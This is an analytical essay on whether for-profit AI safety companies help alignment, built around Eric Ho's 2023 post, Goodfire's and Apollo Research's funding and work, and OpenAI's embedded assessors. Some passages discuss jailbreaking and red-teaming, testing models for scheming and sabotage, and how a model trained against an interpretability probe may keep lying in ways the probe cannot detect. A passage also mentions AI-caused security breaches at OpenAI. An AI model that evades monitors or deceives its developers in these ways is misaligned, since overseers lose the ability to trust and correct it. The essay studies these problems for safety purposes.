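# Do For-Profit AI Safety Companies Help or Harm Alignment? The Debate Around Eric Ho's 2023 Post

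## What Eric Ho proposed in 2023 and how readers answered

A for-profit AI safety company is a business that may pay profits to its owners and states that making AI safer is one of its main purposes. It might sell tests of AI models, software that monitors models while they work, or tools for studying their inner workings. Most AI safety organisations are still non-profits, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a post from April 2026. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether more companies would help. Supporters hope companies can attract money and people that charities cannot. Critics fear that the need for revenue will pull companies away from safety, that their work will make AI more powerful, or that their products will make AI look safer than it is.

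On 14 December 2023, Eric Ho made the hopeful case that for-profit companies could help AI alignment in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that had raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers. He left it that year because he feared a catastrophe from AI. He called the post a "brain dump" and asked for feedback.

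Four weeks before Ho's post, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. It was the board of a non-profit that controlled the business so that profit would not override the mission. Anyone raising money for a safety company in December 2023 was talking to investors who had just watched this happen.

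Ho wrote about "alignment", which here means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several concepts that go by that name. Under one of them, Task Reliability, a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it, so a firm that stops a shop's chatbot from making mistakes is already doing alignment. People who fear a catastrophe want much more than that. Ho's list includes products that meet the narrower goal and products aimed at the more ambitious one, and much of the debate depends on whether selling the first kind leads to the second.

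### The argument

Ho's reasons for thinking that companies could make a large contribution come down to four premises:

1. Companies attract a different pool of talent from non-profits.
2. A company with venture capital can grow much faster than a non-profit, because donors' generosity does not cap its growth.
3. Spending on risk and compliance will grow along with revenue from generative AI, and will reach a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all spending on AI.
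4. A company that starts with short-term safety problems will put itself in a position to tackle the long-term ones.

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies for part ownership, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. It appealed to Ho because it comes from outside the small world of AI safety donors. *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?*, a post with a similar message, starts from the shortage of money in that world, where funders could support only a small share of the projects they found promising and many researchers earned a fraction of what industry would have paid them. Donors can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable programme built on a cryptocurrency fortune, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, according to *Why AI safety should be for profit*, and ended when the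 fortune collapsed in 2022.

The claims about talent and venture money are causal. If they are right, choosing to be a company changes who applies for jobs and how much money there is to pay them. The claim about risk and compliance is a forecast, which Ho presented as a guess based on comparable spending in finance and cybersecurity. If it is right, every $100 billion spent on AI brings roughly $5 billion to $9 billion of spending on risk and compliance, and a small share of that is enough to sustain a business.

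Premise 4 is also a forecast, but it rests on a causal claim, and Ho's argument depends on it most. Even if talent and investors came and compliance budgets grew as Ho expected, all the money and effort could go into keeping chatbots from insulting customers or leaking their data, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A good market contributes to alignment only through the step from short-term to long-term problems. Ho gave that step one sentence and no example of a company that had taken it.

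### The businesses

Ho described eleven possible businesses in four groups. He acknowledged that some addressed catastrophic risk more directly than others, but said all of them could put a founder in a strong position to help later. This last claim is premise 4 again, and several of the ideas depend on it entirely.

The first group concerns robustness, meaning whether a model keeps behaving properly when conditions change or someone attacks it. The simplest idea is a subscription platform that generates and manages test cases for companies that build products on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The tests would help these companies notice when a new version of the model does worse than the old one. Ho's impression was that most companies used no software for this. The product sounds useful, but Ho did not argue that it would reduce catastrophic risk.

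Red-teaming has a clearer connection to safety. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Ho's company would employ skilled human attackers and train a model to produce hostile prompts automatically. Its customers would be ordinary businesses and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its work would make models harder to misuse or "jailbreak" (talk out of their safeguards). Ho thought that red-teaming, evals and data labelling were about all that frontier developers wanted to buy at the time. He judged that market small, though each customer might pay a lot.

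Evals, short for evaluations, test what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. Of Ho's ideas, this one addressed catastrophic risk most directly, because evals could show that a model can help build a weapon before the model is released. Ho thought the case for a safety benefit was strong. He expected the customers to include every company that deploys a frontier model, not only the developers, because a little retraining can easily remove a model's safeguards. He saw competition from non-profits, which were offering evals for free, and a risk that governments would take over the work with mandatory audits. He also distinguished between auditors and evaluators. Auditors check that a company follows the required practices, largely with software, while evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, largely by hand. Ho thought auditing was the better business because it could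 grow more easily, though it addresses catastrophic risk less directly.

Monitoring shows the same gap. The software would read everything a customer's model produces, show patterns of failure on a dashboard and alert a human when something looks wrong. Ho was confident that this market would exist, and he worried about competition from start-ups that had already raised $50 million to $100 million and from established firms such as Datadog that sold monitoring for ordinary software. The hope for safety was that monitoring would provide a "warning shot", an early sight of a dangerous capability in a model already in use. But he conceded that most of what customers would want to watch for would be mundane.

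The next group of ideas, which Ho admitted were early, was about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps rather than just answering questions. In the copy he posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, Ho wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did not seem quite able to do the planning that most valuable work requires, and he bet that GPT-5 would. He proposed test environments where businesses could try out their agents, if anyone could build environments varied enough to suit most of them. He also proposed a framework for developers that lists which actions an agent may take in each situation and blocks everything else. Businesses would pay for it because unpredictable behaviour was keeping them from using language models at all. Ho argued that the world would be safer if such a framework became the standard way of building agents. There would also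 be more agents, sooner, as readers noted.

In cybersecurity, he imagined an AI guard on every device that reads emails and listens to calls to detect scams and intrusions. A second product would watch websites for bots and attackers. Companies would pay to protect themselves from fraud, and families might pay to protect a grandmother. The guard could also reduce catastrophic risk if frontier developers used it to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or if power companies used it to withstand attacks on the grid. This is one of the better fits on the list because the same product serves both ordinary and critical customers.

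The ideas in the research group are the most ambitious. One was to start a company that automates some kind of work, such as a recruiter's first phone call or talk therapy, and that cannot succeed without doing safety research. For instance, a recruiting model's decisions would have to be explainable, if only to show that they were free of bias. Ho himself said the weak point was finding a field where the business really needs the research. Another idea was to hire graduate students and other experts to label training data, including examples of safe and unsafe behaviour in areas like biology and nuclear physics. Frontier developers were already paying for such data, but Ho was unsure how long they would need people to produce it, since models might eventually generate it.

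The last of the research ideas was software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it behaves as it does. Researchers would use it to work faster. Companies that have to explain their models' decisions, perhaps because a regulator requires it, would pay for it. The software would probably be free and open source, with paid support. Ho called the field "quite early", but he later co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability company.

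### What Ho conceded

Ho did not claim that companies are inherently better than non-profits or government regulation. He noted that any venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success. He also acknowledged that profit and mission can conflict, and proposed that companies earn their money, as far as possible, by carrying out their mission.

That is good advice, but it is in some tension with premise 4. A company that starts with short-term problems and plans to reach the long-term ones later earns its money, for now, from something other than its final purpose. The advice fits the premise only when the same methods serve both kinds of problem, as with the guard against intruders, and fits poorly when the customer wants a dashboard and the founder wants to prevent a catastrophe.

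Ho recommended becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a US form of for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. He allowed that stronger structures might be preferable, but he expected them to make it hard to raise money after the "OpenAI debacle", and he saw little benefit in them for a company that poses little catastrophic risk itself. This reasoning addresses the danger that a company does something terrible, but not the danger that it gradually stops doing anything useful for safety, which his readers went on to raise.

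Ho's last concession was that it is hard to make AI safer without also making it more capable, easier to use or easier to deploy. He thought it better to advance safety and capabilities (what AI systems can do) together than to let others advance capabilities alone. This assumes that capabilities advance at about the same pace either way, and the choice seems harder if a safety company's work brings powerful AI sooner.

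### The comments

The post received nineteen comments on LessWrong, including five replies from Ho. It received one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, from a reader who liked it and thought more people should see it.

Most of the comments on LessWrong added ideas to the list. Readers suggested tools for proving that a person is human or that a particular AI produced a text, agents that filter the information people take in, and businesses that help farmers, shippers or investors coordinate. Someone pointed Ho to Lionheart Ventures, an investment firm interested in reducing such risks, where he already knew someone. One commenter warmly supported auditing and considered evals a weaker version of it, closer to what accountants call a review, which has looser rules on conflicts of interest. But the commenter thought auditing faced a large obstacle, because an audit needs a standard to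 audit against and nobody yet had a theory of alignment that could supply one.

Readers discussed the worry about speeding up AI only briefly, in connection with agents. Ho had cited an argument by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, that making agents more capable is neutral or even positive. One reader agreed and saw agents as a way to fund alignment research, but called the matter "highly debatable" and wished that somebody would debate it. Nobody in the thread really took up the argument, though another commenter doubted that it made sense to "join the race" if systems built on language models might prove impossible to control. The charge of safety-washing, which means presenting something as an improvement in safety when it does little for safety, did not come up in the thread and entered the debate later.

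The main objection was about incentives, and it came from Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their users. He thought profitable safety work was possible but hard, because the forces pulling a company towards profit are more tangible than those pulling it towards safety. Ho agreed, and replied that the business model was critical and that culture and investors mattered too. More than two years later, *Why AI safety should be for profit* quotes the objection as one of the main arguments against its position. Apollo itself has since become a public benefit corporation, a change it announced together with *The case for AGI safety products*.

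One reader objected that Hobbhahn's points all amount to saying that people could do better alignment work if they did not have to worry about profits. The reader agreed that this was true, but said it helped only those with another source of money, which most people who wanted to work on alignment did not have. The reader asked whether they were supposed to keep a day job and do alignment at night. Another commenter added that, with grants so scarce, people should ask how good they are as scientists compared with everyone else applying, and that those whose gifts lie in engineering or business should look for other ways to help. On this view, the alternative to a safety company with mixed motives is no safety work at all, rather than a well-funded institute with pure motives, provided that the company's money and people would not have reached safety work another way.

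## Whether companies bring new money and people to safety work

A safety company sells shares to investors and spends the money on staff and computing. Some of the staff's work makes AI safer, and the rest keeps customers happy. If the company succeeds, its founders, early employees and investors become rich, and some of them pay for more safety work or start their own companies.

News of a funding round gives only the total raised, which can be much more than the company adds to safety work. Suppose a company raises $10 million, of which $1 million comes from people who would otherwise have given it to a safety charity. That leaves $9 million of new money. If the staff spend a third of their time on safety, $3 million of that pays for safety work. If half of the people doing that work would have done much the same elsewhere, the company has added about $1.5 million worth. These fractions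 are made up, and a real company could do much better or much worse.

### Goodfire's money and the donors' money

Ho's own company, Goodfire, is the obvious test of his claim about venture capital. Deng (2024) announced its first funding round in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Goodfire later announced two larger rounds in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

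| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Menlo Ventures, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures |
| 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | B Capital | Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire raised $207 million over the three rounds, in about eighteen months. General technology investors led all three, and firms like Lightspeed and B Capital seem very unlikely to have given the money to a safety charity instead. So most of it was probably new to safety, at least to the extent that Goodfire's work is safety work. This is less clear for the money from Anthropic, which does its own interpretability research, and from Eric Schmidt, who already pays for safety research through his foundation, Schmidt Sciences.

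Goodfire's latest round equals about a quarter of what the main AI safety donors gave in 2025 and about 8 percent of what they expect to give in 2026. These shares are based on Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The totals are rough, partly because some money is counted twice when one funder pays another. The 2026 total also includes $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, is allocating to catastrophic risks in general, and an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of the AI grants in question by November.

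Ho's claim that donors' generosity caps the growth of a non-profit described 2023 well but fits 2026 less well. Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to a single organisation, Resolution, which is more than Goodfire has raised in any one round. Its call for new founders, Project Tailwind, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Donors can also move quickly, though speed was supposed to be an advantage of investors. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes approving $10 million for a mathematician's new institute twelve days after the first conversation.

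Donors may soon have far more money to give away. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will donate 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving across all causes, at which point good places to give would be scarcer than money. The Next Web pointed out that much of this depends on the same handful of AI companies. Venture capital offers little protection from that risk, since a crash in AI shares would also frighten investors in AI start-ups.

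Venture capital still has the advantage of size. *There should be more alignment-driven startups*, by the software company AE Studio, says that more money might be available for investment than for donation. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and also makes grants, put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, roughly a hundred times what the listed safety donors expect to give this year. But a safety company can raise this money only for work that investors expect to make a profit.

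### Investors and incubators with a mission

A few funds specifically look for safety companies. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, founded the Safe AI Fund. Its holdings include Lucid Computing, which proves where in the world an AI model is running; the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against digital attacks. Juniper Ventures backed Goodfire in 2024 and 2026. Lionheart Ventures, which a reader recommended to Ho, is another such fund. The venture firm Fifty Years (50Y) runs a programme for AI founders.

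Other funders both donate and invest. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give away up to $100 million in 2026 and also buys shares in companies in its areas of interest. Halcyon Futures offers new non-profits grants of up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies. It says it has helped launch thirty organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million.

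Money from funds that exist to reduce AI risk is the least likely to be additional, because they would probably have spent it on that anyway. When Macroscopic buys shares, for example, it has less left for grants. The argument for such funds is that they invest before ordinary investors are interested, and so bring in other people's money later. Halcyon's $500 million could be strong evidence for this, but it is hard to judge without knowing how much came from outside the field and how much would have come without Halcyon. Juniper's money may not have made much difference at Goodfire, since it joined rounds that larger, ordinary firms led.

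Coefficient Giving has also begun to invest in AI safety and biosecurity companies, and it expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. By default, it donates all its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can suspect it of making AI policy grants to benefit its own portfolio. That seems a sensible way to handle the conflict of interest, but it means that if one of these companies becomes hugely valuable, Coefficient's share of the gain will fund mosquito nets rather than more safety work.

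Incubators work at an even earlier stage. BlueDot's Incubator Week lasts five days and offers up to $200,000 to participants whose pitch succeeds. Manifund reports fifty past participants, who have raised more than $10 million in outside funding. In London, Catalyze Impact took eleven new organisations through its programme in winter 2024–25 and let founders choose whether to form a company or a non-profit.

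Seldon Lab, a twelve-week programme in San Francisco, accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien, a small safety organisation, gave this as one of its reasons for changing from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation in 2026. It also complained, "Grant cycles move slower than the market we're trying to shape." The conversion itself added no safety work, since the same people continued with the same plan. It helps only if it brings in money or staff that the non-profit could not have attracted. Anyone who counts new safety companies as new safety work would include Luthien and Apollo Research before either had attracted that additional money or staff.

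### How big the market could be

Investors will keep funding AI safety companies only if customers buy their products. If Ho was right that roughly 5 to 9 percent of AI spending will go to risk and compliance, a hypothetical $1 trillion a year in AI spending would include $50 billion to $90 billion for that work.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as AI spending. It usually includes chips and data centres, which need little compliance software. If these take $600 billion of the trillion, and only the other $400 billion leads to spending on risk, the same percentages yield $20 billion to $36 billion. The definition of risk and compliance matters just as much. A figure for governance software, which records who uses which model and for what, will be far smaller than one that also includes testing, and smaller still than one that includes every security product with AI in it. Ho's list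 of businesses could include all of these. His forecast was also for the coming decade, so spending in 2026 could show whether the trend is right but could not refute the forecast.

His argument could hold even if this estimate is far off. A tenth of 1 percent of a trillion dollars is $1 billion a year, which is enough revenue for several companies of Goodfire's size. The problem is who the customers are. *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, written by a founder who sells evals mainly to researchers, notes that customers at AI developers or in government are few, and advises charging them more. Higher prices can keep a small company in business, but they fall far short of producing the growth that venture investors want. That growth is easier to find by selling to ordinary businesses with everyday concerns.

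Ralston is more hopeful about this than most. *How profits can drive AI safety* compares the opportunity to cybersecurity, which Ralston describes as a $300 billion industry that made people confident enough to do business online. Its customers did not need to be persuaded to care about humanity. Investors in safety start-ups are likewise "chasing returns", with a safer world as a side effect. Yet even Ralston, who runs a fund that invests in such start-ups, concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve existential threats from misaligned systems or prevent permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance. Those problems need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. Existential threats from misaligned systems are what led Ho to leave his company, and on Ralston's account the pursuit of profit would mostly not reduce them.

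### Whether the people are new

If money is getting easier to find, attracting people matters more. Coefficient Giving calls talent the most important constraint on what its new organisations can achieve, and it wants them to pay competitive salaries. It will consider funding public benefit corporations but no other kind of company, and it warns that a company's revenue "won't necessarily track the impact you care about."

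In its 2026 case for start-ups, BlueDot argues that companies can recruit people whom charities cannot, because they can offer shares that may become very valuable and the prestige of a widely used product. If a company succeeds, its early employees gain money and a reputation that they can put into further safety work. BlueDot also warns against assuming that the market will fill a gap unprompted. Online payments, for example, had existed since the 1990s, but it took until 2010 for Stripe to make them easy for programmers. BlueDot acknowledges that part of its argument depends on companies adding people to the field rather than just moving them over from non-profits.

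Goodfire is a mixed case. Two of its three founders, Ho and the chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, came from RippleMatch. Balsam looks like a gain for safety work. Ho does too, in a way, though his worries about AI would presumably have led him to other safety work. The third, chief scientist Tom McGrath, had founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, so he was already doing this kind of research with a large company's resources. Goodfire says its wider team came from frontier developers and top research universities and includes people who left start-ups and non-profits they had founded, but it has not said how many came from each.

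An interpretability researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to Goodfire does not enlarge the field. The move may still help if the researcher gets more done there, or if DeepMind hires and trains a replacement. But the gain is smaller than Ho's phrase "different pool of talent" suggests, and that description fits Balsam much better than McGrath.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, argued in November 2025 that the field undervalues founders, because it has many applicants but too few organisations to employ them. Applications from would-be researchers were growing 80 percent a year and applications from mentors 120 percent, while the research workforce was growing only 25 percent. At 25 percent a year, the field would become about six times larger in eight years. Kidd wanted it to become ten to a hundred times larger in that time, which would take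 growth of 33 to 78 percent a year.

Kidd attributes the shortage of builders partly to temperament. He says people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, which doesn't help them win over investors or release products. He also blames the higher status and pay the field gives researchers, and grantmakers who have sometimes held back organisations that wanted to grow quickly. Kidd acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest as a founder and less evidence than he would have liked. *AI Safety as a YC Startup* reports the same shortage, based on experience of trying to hire builders.

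Most of this also applies to founders of non-profits. MATS and many of the organisations Kidd praised are not companies. His argument supports Ho's only if some able founders would start a company but not a non-profit. That is plausible, but growth rates cannot show it.

### Whether safety should copy the investors' appetite for risk

Cleo Nardo disagreed with Kidd, arguing that safety founders should be averse to risk. Venture investors like bold founders because an investor can lose only the money invested, while the possible gain has no limit. But the harm a safety company does to the world can far exceed the money invested in it.

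Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of ten companies. One returns $30 million and the rest return nothing, so the investor makes a $20 million profit. Suppose also that one of the ten does 30 points of good for safety, one does 30 points of harm, perhaps by helping someone build a dangerous system sooner, and the other eight have no effect. The total effect on safety is zero. If the bets were riskier, so that the best company returned $60 million and the good and harm each doubled to 60 points, the investor's profit would rise to $50 million, but the total effect on safety would still be zero. The investor also loses at most $1 million on the harmful company, and could even profit from it if it is the one that made the money.

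Nardo also pointed to the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each decide alone whether to do something risky, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to go ahead. A field that encourages bold founders will get more such people.

Kidd replied that a start-up would find it hard to do much harm, because so much of the economy is already pushing AI capabilities forward. In the example, the harm would fall from 30 points to something like 2. The ten companies would then do 28 points of net good, and the wilder set would do 56 even if its harm doubled as well, so boldness would be better for the world too. The best explanation for why a small company could do 30 points of good but hardly any harm is that safety is neglected. BlueDot cites an estimate that capabilities receive about 250 times as much funding as safety, so a million dollars increases safety funding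 by a far larger proportion than it would increase capabilities funding.

This argument works for companies that stay small, but a venture portfolio depends on the rare company that becomes large. Kidd allowed exceptions, such as a new frontier developer or a toxic advocacy group. One commenter on *AI Safety as a YC Startup* worried that if most directions a company can take are harmful, and good ones are hard to find, founders who aim mainly for size will do harm in proportion to their success. Kidd also argued that even if safety founders should be cautious, the field could do more for the few competent ones it has.

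## How the need for revenue changes a safety company

A safety company that grows needs customers, and its customers may want something other than safety. In a comment on Eric Ho's post, Marius Hobbhahn said he expected that even when founders start with good intentions, their business and the most useful safety research would be closely aligned at first but diverge over time.

### Hobbhahn's warnings

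A company may build a product solely to fund its safety research. Suppose it has twenty staff, half on the product and half on research, and a large customer will leave unless a new feature is ready by spring. Moving the three best researchers to the product is sensible, because the company can't pay its staff without that customer. The next year, another customer wants something. Research rarely has a customer who threatens to leave, so the company keeps putting the product first.

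An evals firm faces a different temptation, which is to spend its time testing ordinary businesses' chatbots. It starts with the most capable models because they are the most likely to be dangerous, but only a few companies make those, and far more businesses have chatbots to test. To use invented prices, five frontier developers paying $1 million a year each would bring in $5 million, while a thousand ordinary businesses paying $50,000 each would bring in $50 million. Testing a shop's chatbot is honest work, but it does very little to prevent a catastrophe.

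Hobbhahn also feared that each step would be easy to justify. A founder can always say that a profitable detour will help the company grow or hire, and sometimes it will. But people who invested because of the product will object if the company drops it, and staff who joined to release software may leave if the company returns to research. After a few steps, the founders may be unable to go back even if they want to.

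He advised founders to be confident that the two goals would stay compatible when things got hard, to build a culture that could resist the pull of profit, and to take money only from funders who truly accepted the mission.

### Whether donors distort less than customers

The reply to Hobbhahn in 2023 was that the alternative was often no funding at all. That is less true now that donors have much more to give, but it still holds for founders whom the few main donors have turned down.

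BlueDot replies that non-profits also have to please someone, usually grantmakers and the committees that choose papers for prestigious conferences. They can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out, while a company finds out when nobody buys its product. BlueDot also sees some mission drift as a benefit, because a company with a bad plan should abandon it. But it concedes that many start-ups with a strong safety plan will drift into pure capabilities work or neighbouring markets.

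An adviser on AI safety careers disagrees. The adviser accepts that donors distort a non-profit's aims, but argues that most donors want to improve the world, whereas customers usually want to improve their own lives. A non-profit therefore ends up following its donors' judgement of what would help. The adviser recommends trying to start a non-profit first, and a company only if donors refuse to fund it.

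The adviser seems right about most of the businesses on Ho's list. Sales show whether customers like a product, but not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely, because no customer will notice a catastrophe that didn't happen. BlueDot's argument is stronger when the customer faces the danger directly. For example, a developer whose own agents might sabotage its research has good reason to care whether a monitoring tool works.

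### Apollo Research becomes a company

Hobbhahn's own organisation tested his advice in January 2026, when Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, and becoming a public benefit corporation. Its reasons were similar to Ho's. It said that demand for its research and evals was growing faster than a non-profit could easily meet, and that it expected safety for frontier AI to become a large market, which it wanted to shape.

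Hobbhahn warned about these reasons in 2023, when he said that a founder can easily justify a move towards profit as good for growth. He added that this is sometimes true, and Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might make this change. So the better test is whether Apollo's safeguards address the dangers he described.

Apollo set up a separate team to build products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents, and promised to expand its research too. Having separate teams makes it easier to notice staff moving from research to products, but can't prevent it. Charitable money will continue to pay for some of the research and probably protects it better, because Apollo can't easily spend a research grant on sales.

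Apollo's safeguard against drifting towards ordinary customers is weaker. It promised to keep evaluating frontier models and to offer its product first to companies leading in building or using agents, but it then plans to adapt the tools for a broader market. This is close to the path Hobbhahn described, except that Apollo has chosen it openly and says it works on problems whose solutions should carry over to much more capable systems. Whether this is drift depends on whether those solutions do carry over.

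Apollo followed his advice on investors closely. 50Y led its first round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the Safe AI Fund, all investors with a safety mission. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take, so it had some choice among them. The new company also paid the non-profit for the intellectual property it took over, at a price set by an outside valuation firm. This stops investors from getting for free what donors had paid for, but it doesn't affect what the company does next.

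Apollo's record since then looks good, and the company has not retreated from frontier models. In July 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. In May it was hiring for both its scheming research and its monitoring work, and in September Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. But Hobbhahn's warning was about drift over time, and less than a year has passed. Publications also can't show how many of Apollo's best people now work on the product.

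That product, a monitoring tool called Watcher, creates a conflict of interest that Hobbhahn did not mention in 2023. In November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) set out how Apollo thinks outsiders should test the monitors that developers use on their own agents. An evaluator that also sells monitors has something to gain from finding that a developer's monitor is poor. The proposal may be sound, but Apollo will have to keep its sales staff separate from anyone who runs the tests.

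### Goodfire moves from studying models to shaping them

Goodfire's plan is more ambitious than the interpretability software Ho proposed in 2023. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, says he wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns during training.

Training normally teaches a model everything in an example. If the examples are maths problems solved in pirate slang, the model learns both the maths and the slang. Goodfire's tools would split each change to the model into labelled parts, then keep the maths and discard the slang. This would help alignment when the unwanted part is flattery or deceit. McGrath also expects the method to let models learn from fewer examples, which would appeal to customers who care only about performance.

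Critics fear that using a measuring tool in training will make it unreliable. Suppose a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, catches 90 of the 100 false statements a model makes in a test. Developers then train the model to avoid whatever sets off the probe. When they repeat the test, the probe catches only five. The model may now make only about six false statements, or it may still make 100 but have learned to make them in a way the probe can't detect. The probe gives the same result either way, so the developers can no longer use it to tell which happened.

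McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, the probe therefore reads a frozen copy of the model, which training can't change. The model in training can't increase its reward by rearranging its internal activity, so it has to change what it writes. This kept working over billions of tokens, or fragments of text, and McGrath was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the newly trained model. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about deception, because people can check a hallucination against the facts, whereas the truth about a deception may be hidden inside the model.

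He also proposes using some interpretability tools only in training and others only for testing. Training tools run all the time, so they must use little compute, while a final test can use slower tools that need more. But different tools may miss the same problems, and McGrath acknowledges that the most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent information. He also calls all these solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run. Goodfire will find it harder to wait for those tests if a large customer wants the method sooner.

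### Who would buy it

In February 2026, McGrath told critics online that frontier developers were very unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers. He gave commercial reasons. There are few such developers and each would want exclusive use, so a deal would have to be enormous. At that price, a developer would try to build the technology itself, which its own researchers are well placed to do. He would not promise to refuse frontier developers, though, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools. He also said that a good safety technique is worthless unless someone uses it when it matters, and admitted that he had not worked out how to get Goodfire's techniques used in those situations.

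One critic answered that a developer could buy Goodfire, which would give the developer exclusive use and end the need to keep secrets from a supplier. The critic added that selling to a frontier developer had worked well for other AI start-ups. The critic also couldn't see where else investors expected the profits to come from. McGrath said that training with interpretability was one of several directions and not crucial to profitability, but the critic had heard otherwise from people who knew the company.

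Nine months later, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* showed that the critic had a point. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times while their staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. OpenAI considered a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks also covered a possible partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned the purchase down because it thought it could be more valuable another way.

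The critic correctly predicted that a frontier developer would want to buy Goodfire, but did not foresee that Goodfire would refuse. A sale could have roughly quadrupled the February investors' money within the year. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders are not just building a company to sell, though they may expect a better offer later.

At Goodfire, the financial pressure ran in the opposite direction from the one Hobbhahn feared for evals firms, because the money came from frontier AI companies, where safety work matters most. But a safety company courted by a rich AI company may find it hard to judge that company's models impartially.

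### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, outside groups whose staff work inside OpenAI with access to some internal models and records. Goodfire and Apollo are companies. The other two assessors are non-profits: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Transluce, which studies how they behave.

| Assessor | Form | What it examines | Some of the terms |
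|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Company | The inner workings of models in training, to find and fix problems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some of what it learns |
| METR | Non-profit | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
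| Transluce | Non-profit | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI; a public report |

The terms for companies and non-profits differ less than one might expect. OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, and both can tell readers if this affected their conclusions. Apollo's terms say that OpenAI can't demand the removal of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. Goodfire differs from both because its main readers are the people whose work it examines. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and is glad that OpenAI is getting the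 help.

All four need OpenAI's permission to see anything, which gives OpenAI influence over them even when no money changes hands. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee. In November it accepted less, and so did Transluce, which has no investors to satisfy; refusing would have left both with no access.

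By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Whoever is right, a company with investors publicly criticised one of the most important developers in its market within weeks of gaining access. That counts against the fear that for-profit evaluators will always stay silent. It also shows the value of the right to explain an assessment's limits in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the deal.

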